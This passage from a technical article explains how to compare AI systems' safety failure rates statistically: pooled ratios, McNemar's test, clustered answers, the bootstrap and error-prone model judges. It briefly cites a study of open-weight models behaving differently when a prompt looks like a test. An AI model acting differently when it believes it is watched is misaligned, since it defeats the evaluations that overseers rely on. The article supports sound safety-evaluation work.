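Usually the problem is that real variation goes undetected. Suppose two categories each have ten failures, counting both systems together, and both systems ran the same number of trials. System A's true failure rate is twice B's in one category and half of B's in the other, so the ratio of their rates differs by a factor of four between categories. The exact test would detect this difference only about 16% of the time.

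Simulations in medical statistics have found that tests for whether the odds ratio varies across strata often miss real variation when data are sparse. In *A Monte Carlo investigation of homogeneity tests of the odds ratio*, Jones, O'Gorman and colleagues (1989) compared seven such tests and found generally low power, especially in sparse data. They recommend two tests by Liang and Self for sparse data, and the Breslow-Day test only for data that are not sparse. *Exact and asymptotic tests for homogeneity in several 2 x 2 tables* found that exact tests, including Zelen's, kept their false-alarm rates at the intended level in sparse data. But neither exact nor approximate tests had much power in small strata, even when the odds ratios varied a lot.

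More strata make variation easier to detect if they contain enough events. In one setting from *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials*, the Breslow-Day test detected real variation in 22% of simulated data sets with four medical centers and in 37% with eight. Double-zero strata add no information to this test either.

Tests of whether risk differences vary have similar problems. *Testing the homogeneity of risk differences with sparse count data* (2018) studies the case closest to a safety evaluation, in which failures are few but trials may be many. It finds that existing tests either have the wrong false-alarm rate or lack power, and it proposes a new test.

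A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence of homogeneity. In the eight-stratum data set, the Breslow-Day statistic is 0.26 with two degrees of freedom (p = 0.88), even though the 95% interval for the risk ratio in stratum 2 alone runs from 0.06 to 4.4, so A could be far safer than B there or far less safe. An evaluator should decide whether to pool based on what is known about the systems and the harms, and should publish the separate counts whatever the test result.

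### Random-effects versions

When results vary between studies, many medical reviewers use a *random-effects model*, which treats the true log ratio in each stratum as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's mean. If *v* is the variance of one stratum's estimated log ratio and τ² is the variance of the true log ratios, the stratum's weight is 1/(*v* + τ²). When τ² is much larger than the values of *v*, the weights are almost equal.

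Cochrane's "random-effects Mantel-Haenszel method" uses these weights. It uses the Mantel-Haenszel estimate only to measure how far the strata disagree, and then estimates τ² from that measure. metafor's maintainer demonstrates this on three studies of antibiotics for sore throat. The standard random-effects model estimated τ² as 0.110 and the Cochrane version as 0.118, and both gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.52. The actual Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio was 0.49.

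The random-effects version needs a log ratio and a variance from every stratum before it pools them, so it can't handle zeros as the Mantel-Haenszel method can. In the two-harm example, the severe harm has no log ratio. Dropping it leaves only the minor harm, with a ratio of 6 against A. Adding 0.5 to the severe harm's counts instead gives a pooled ratio of about 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 42. With only two strata, the method can barely estimate τ².

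Some random-effects methods can handle zeros. *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (2026) models the counts directly, in fixed-effects and random-effects versions. It combined five studies of corticosteroids and gut bleeding, most with no events in one group, without adding anything to the counts.

The random-effects mean may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. It treats the tested harms as a random sample from a hypothetical population of harms, but evaluators choose categories deliberately. It also ignores severity, since it gives a minor harm nearly the same weight as a serious one.

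Rice and Hansen (2024), in *Exact meta-analysis for 2×2 tables with rare outcomes*, let the odds ratio differ between strata without treating the strata as a random sample, and estimate an overall odds ratio for the studies at hand. Given the number of failures in each stratum, A's total behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses with different probabilities. A theorem by Hoeffding implies that an exact interval that assumes equal probabilities still has at least its stated coverage when they differ, though it is a little too wide.

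They checked this for two strata with 500 people per group and 25 events in each stratum. The odds ratios ranged from about 0.37 to 2.7 and could differ between the strata. The 95% intervals contained the overall odds ratio 95.4% to 97.8% of the time. In the rosiglitazone trials, the usual interval for the odds ratio of a heart attack was 1.03 to 1.98. Allowing the odds ratio to vary and using the exact method gave an only slightly wider interval, 1.01 to 2.00. For an evaluator who cares about the harms in the test and accepts the information weights, this approach is a more natural choice than a random-effects model.

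## What changes when prompts are shared, answers are repeated and judges err?

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent and that every label is correct. Safety evaluations rarely meet either assumption, because the two systems usually answer the same prompts, each prompt often gets several answers, and another language model, which can make mistakes, usually labels the failures.

### Shared prompts and McNemar's test

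If both systems answer each prompt once, an evaluator can treat every prompt as its own stratum. Then *n* = *m* = 1 and *N* = 2, and each prompt has one of four results.

| Result | Added to the odds-ratio sums (A, B) | Added to the risk-ratio sums (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A fails | ½, 0 | ½, 0 |
| Only B fails | 0, ½ | 0, ½ |
| Both fail | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Neither fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let *f* be the number of prompts that only A failed and *g* the number that only B failed. Silcocks found that the pooled odds ratio is *f*/*g*. Prompts on which both systems are safe drop out, as double-zero strata always do. Prompts that both failed also drop out. The pooled risk ratio includes the prompts that both failed and equals A's total failures divided by B's.

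In the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, each disagreement adds ½ or −½ to the summed difference and ¼ to the variance. The test statistic is therefore

(*f* − *g*)² ÷ (*f* + *g*),

which is the statistic of *McNemar's test*, published in 1947. The exact version asks how often *f* + *g* coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates it with 20 tasks, of which a new method alone solved eight and an old method alone solved one. The exact p-value is 0.039, and the 11 tasks on which the methods agreed do not affect it. They do affect the difference in success rates, which is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points.

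Pairing helps most when the systems fail on the same prompts. Suppose both fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts, A alone fails on 12 and B alone on three. The risk ratio is 32/23, or 1.39. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the 95% interval is 0.82 to 2.36. With each prompt as a stratum, the Greenland-Robins formula gives 1.05 to 1.84, because the 20 double failures no longer add to the variance. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.035, and the unpaired test gives 0.22.

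The pooled odds ratio in this example is 12/3 = 4, far from the risk ratio of 1.39, although both systems fail on only 2–3% of prompts. The two ratios are close only if failures are rare within every stratum, and here both systems fail on a few of the same prompts. The risk ratio better describes how much more often A fails.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared sample sizes for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Those models were answering ordinary benchmark questions, where shared errors are common. For rare safety failures, this ratio is the total number of failures divided by the number of disagreements. It is 55/15, or 3.7, in the example above, but would be 1 if the systems never failed on the same prompt.

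A paired comparison can remain uncertain even with a large set of prompts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on at every size. For the largest model, the gap was 1.72 percentage points and the exact McNemar p-value was 0.0535.

### A pooled odds ratio of 3,411.5

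Paired results also fit in a 2×2 table, so it is easy to put them into the wrong formula. Kadadekar (2026) describes such a mistake in *Technical Report 149*, one researcher's own report from May 2026 on three small models (roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters). Kadadekar tested whether storing a model's working memory of the conversation in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers makes the model less safe. Each model answered the prompts of four safety benchmarks under both settings, which gave 3,537 usable pairs in 12 strata.

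The first analysis found a pooled odds ratio of 3,411.5, with a 95% interval of 1,436 to 8,103. Yet the two settings' safety rates differed by no more than about one percentage point in any stratum. The code had counted pairs (both safe, both unsafe, and the two kinds of disagreement) and then used the formula for unpaired counts. That formula multiplies the two kinds of agreement and divides by the product of the two kinds of disagreement. On the benchmark JailbreakBench, all 100 pairs for each model were safe under both settings. After adding 0.5 to each count, the code got

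(100.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 201

for two settings that had never disagreed.

When the unpaired formula is applied to pairs, it measures how well the result under one setting predicts the result under the other, so it cannot show which setting is safer. Swapping the settings' labels reveals the mistake, because the swap should invert the odds ratio but leaves this one unchanged.

The corrected calculation uses only the pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe. In 12 pairs the answer was unsafe only with 8-bit storage, and in 15 only with 16-bit storage. Kadadekar added 0.5 to each total and got 12.5/15.5 = 0.81, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.70. Adding 0.5 only once, to the totals, barely changes the ratio, since 12/15 is 0.80. Kadadekar noticed the error because a ratio in the thousands contradicted the large p-values in the separate strata. The report's conclusion that 8-bit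 storage had no detectable effect did not change, because it was based on other calculations.

The corrected ratio depends only on the 27 disagreements among the 3,537 pairs. The benchmarks JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT supplied six of the 12 strata and 1,237 pairs, but they don't affect the ratio because no model failed on them under either setting. Fifteen of the disagreements came from XSTest, where the failures were refusals of harmless requests. The other 12 involved harmful requests. All of these came from HarmBench, and 11 were about copyright. The 12 split five to seven, for a ratio of 0.71 and an interval of about 0.23 to 2.25. So the report contains very little evidence about dangerous behavior.

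The interval also treats the 27 pairs as independent, although the three models answered the same prompts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) pools McNemar's test across models in a similar way, but only as a secondary check. Its main analysis keeps all results for the same harmful behavior together.

### Ten failures on one prompt

Suppose two systems, A and B, each give ten answers to each of 100 prompts. A fails ten times and B never fails. If the failures were independent, a split of 10 to 0 would have an exact p-value of 0.002. But if all ten came from one prompt, the evaluator has found only one prompt that A handles badly. The other nine failures confirm that the first wasn't due to chance, but they add almost no information about how A handles other prompts.

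Treating each prompt as a stratum makes the result look even stronger, with an exact p-value of about 0.00001. But this only tests whether the systems differ on these 100 prompts, and they clearly do, on one of them. A test of whether A would fail more often on new prompts of the same kind has to treat each prompt as one unit of evidence. Since the systems differ on only one prompt, that test gives a p-value of 1.

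The usual adjustment for a failure rate is the *design effect*,

1 + (*r* − 1)ρ,

where *r* is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Kaur calculates that with 25 answers per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one.

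*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, analyzed 8,830 answers to 350 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15. The answers were therefore worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between model generations were still overwhelming in a test that compared them prompt by prompt. When models are compared, sharing prompts partly offsets the effect of this clustering, because a prompt that is hard for every model raises all their failure rates together.

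Rewritten prompts raise the same problem on a larger scale. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 HarmBench prompts into a benchmark of 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts in 60 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants of each original per language. If a system never failed on 150,000 of the harmful variants, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.002%. Counting only the 200 originals gives a limit of 1.5%. The first limit is far too low, but the second may be too high, because the variants are not mere copies. Olmo, one of the tested models, failed on none of the English originals but on 13.7% of the translated variants.

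*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cautiously counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their answers as one unit. In one of its test sets, this reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 units. Different prompts on one subject can also be correlated. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of the benchmark MMLU-Pro as clusters, the benchmark was too small to reliably separate six of the nine neighboring pairs in the top ten models, up from four.

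An evaluator also has to count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The failure rate per prompt was 1.2%, but the rate per response could have been from 0.24% (one bad response for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (five for each).

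Repeated answers are still useful, because a single answer can be unrepresentative. Latif and colleagues compared a retrained model with the original on 200 harmful prompts. With one answer per prompt, the retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher in one run and 5.5 points lower in another. With eight answers per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval of −1.9 to +1.6. They calculated this interval by resampling prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together.

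### Resampling prompts when few of them fail

This kind of resampling is a *cluster bootstrap*. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well models defend against AI-generated scams and manipulation, uses one. Its prompts belong to 20 families, each with several variants of one scenario. The analysis draws 20 families at random, with repeats allowed, includes every variant of each chosen family, and recalculates the results. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It uses the same draws for every model, so comparisons between models remain paired.

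A *cluster-robust variance* also accounts for correlation within families, but without resampling. For the pooled risk ratio with rare failures, it uses the difference between each family's share of A's scaled failures, Σ(*am*/*N*), and its share of B's, Σ(*bn*/*N*). The variance of the log ratio is approximately the sum of the squares of these differences. Suppose the systems have equal numbers of trials in one stratum, and A fails 12 times and B four times. If all 16 failures come from different prompts, the variance is 12 × (1/12)² + 4 × (1/4)² = 0.33, and the interval for the risk ratio of 3 is 0.97 to 9.3. If ten of A's failures come from one prompt and the other failures all come from different prompts, the variance is 0.96 and the interval is 0.44 to 20.

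Both methods estimate the variation between prompts from the prompts that fail, so they work poorly when few prompts fail. If B failed on only one of many prompts, about 37% of the bootstrap samples would miss that prompt and have no defined risk ratio. The share falls to about 5% with three failing prompts and about 2% with four. An ordinary 95% bootstrap interval therefore has no finite upper limit unless B failed on at least four prompts. *Beyond Detection* leaves out samples with a zero denominator for some of its measures. Doing this for a ratio of failure rates would remove the samples in which B looks safest.

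If neither system failed, every bootstrap sample also contains no failures, and the interval for the risk difference runs from 0 to 0. This affects Kadadekar's conclusion that the two storage settings were equivalent to within 3 percentage points in all 12 strata, which was based on a bootstrap interval for each stratum. By the rule of three, even with no disagreements on 100 JailbreakBench prompts, 8-bit storage alone could still cause failures on up to 3% of such prompts, which is the full equivalence margin.

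*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates the instability. It examined whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 answers each. Refusals were common enough for the standard analysis and the cluster bootstrap to give similar p-values (0.050 and 0.062). For harmful answers, the p-values were further apart (0.025 and 0.18) because some bootstrap samples contained almost none. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result, partly because 99.5% of the bootstrap samples agreed on the direction of the effect. With so few items, it seems safer to treat the effect as unconfirmed.

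An exact test on prompts is a simple alternative. The evaluator records which system failed more often on each prompt, ignores ties, and tests whether the remaining prompts split more unevenly between the systems than chance would explain. A significant result then requires at least six untied prompts, rather than at least six failures.

### False alarms, missed failures and rare events

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the basic formula for a judge that makes mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the share of answers that the judge flags is

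FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*,

where FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags and TPR is the share of real failures that it catches.

Suppose A's true failure rate is 0.1% and B's is 0.3%. The judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers. It then flags 0.60% of A's answers and 0.80% of B's, so the observed risk ratio is 0.75 instead of 0.33. In 10,000 answers from each system, the judge would flag about 60 of A's, of which 10 are real failures, and about 80 of B's, of which 30 are real. More trials would narrow the confidence interval around 0.75 but would not move the estimate toward 0.33.

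The risk difference barely changes, from −0.200 to −0.199 points, because the false alarms raise both rates by almost the same amount. If the judge instead raised no false alarms but missed half of each system's failures, the ratio would still be 0.33 and the difference would shrink to −0.10 points.

False alarms also add counts to empty strata. With the same judge, a double-zero stratum of 340 trials would stay empty only 18% of the time. Adding the expected number of false alarms to every cell of the eight-stratum data set would raise the pooled risk ratio from 0.57 to 0.76. False alarms add counts in proportion to each system's trials, so they pull the ratio toward 1 much as a proportional continuity correction does. A recorded zero can't include false alarms, though the judge may have missed failures there.

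Judges' false-alarm rates are often much higher than 0.5%. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defense for models that process audio, people relabeled 500 answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers (14%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested agents with long-term memory, one set of labels missed two failures and had 112 false alarms, so only 61% of the flagged answers were unsafe. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that if 1% of a medical agent's actions were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. At a fault rate of 0.1%, about 3% would be.

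### When the judge treats the systems differently

The calculations above assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both systems. Even then, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, the two measured failure rates can be wrong by different amounts, because the same error rates apply to different numbers of real failures. If the error rates differ, the judge's mistakes can make equally safe systems appear to differ. Suppose both systems fail 0.1% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of A's safe answers and 0.6% of B's. The observed risk ratio is then 0.57 instead of 1.

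*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that, for this reason, comparing models is more fragile than scoring one. This problem can arise even when the judge favors neither system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that a judge can treat answers to the same task consistently and still make more errors on a new version of an agent, if that version succeeds on tasks where success is harder to recognize.

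*SARSteer* argues that because its judge raises false alarms, the defense works, if anything, better than measured. This would follow if false alarms were equally common with and without the defense. But the judge tended to flag safe answers that mentioned a dangerous topic. If the defense shortened the model's refusals, it would also reduce false alarms, and the measured improvement could be too large.

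The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the measured failure rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge applied each version to six models' answers to 400 HarmBench prompts. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Even when the instructions kept the same structure and description of the judge's role, rewording them moved the rate by up to 20.1 points.

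The two safest models, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, had much smaller swings, but the ratio of their failure rates was extremely unstable when only the wording of the judge's instructions changed. With one wording, both models failed on 4.2% of prompts, a ratio of 1. With another, GPT-4.1 failed on 4.5% and MiniMax M2 on 0.5%, a ratio of 9. With a third, the rates were 5.0% and 0%, so the ratio was undefined.

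The swing was 39.6 points for copyright and 0 for harassment. Copyright also had the highest average failure rate, 17.5%, so it would carry a lot of weight in a pooled risk ratio. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows how much the results differ between wordings but not which wording is right.

### Correcting the labels

If an evaluator knew the judge's error rates, solving the formula for *p* would give the true failure rate:

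*p* = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. Suppose people check 1,000 safe answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.16% to 1.16%. The judge flagged 0.60% of A's answers, so A's corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0.44% down to a negative number, which is meaningless.

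*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a more stable correction. The method uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It keeps the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. Compared with the best existing methods, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that corrects each stratum separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

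The strata in that version are levels of the judge's confidence, not kinds of harm, and the method estimates one system's failure rate instead of comparing two. Shen and colleagues also show that errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. By their formula, at a failure rate of 0.2%, such an error affects the estimate about 500 times as much as an equally large error in the share of failures the judge catches. They tested the method on toxic comments and on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, so the reported gains may not apply to systems that almost never fail.

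When there are few flags, people can check all of them. In the example with 20,000 answers, about 140 checks would remove the 100 or so false alarms and bring the ratio back to about 0.33. The people checking should not know which system wrote each answer, a rule that *SARSteer* followed.

Missed failures are harder to find. If people read 1,000 of B's unflagged answers and found no failures, up to 0.3% of such answers could still be unsafe. That is as high as B's recorded failure rate, so the judge could have missed half of B's failures. The evaluator could instead test the judge on known failures, but most of these would probably come from weaker systems, and the judge might be worse at recognizing a newer system's failures.
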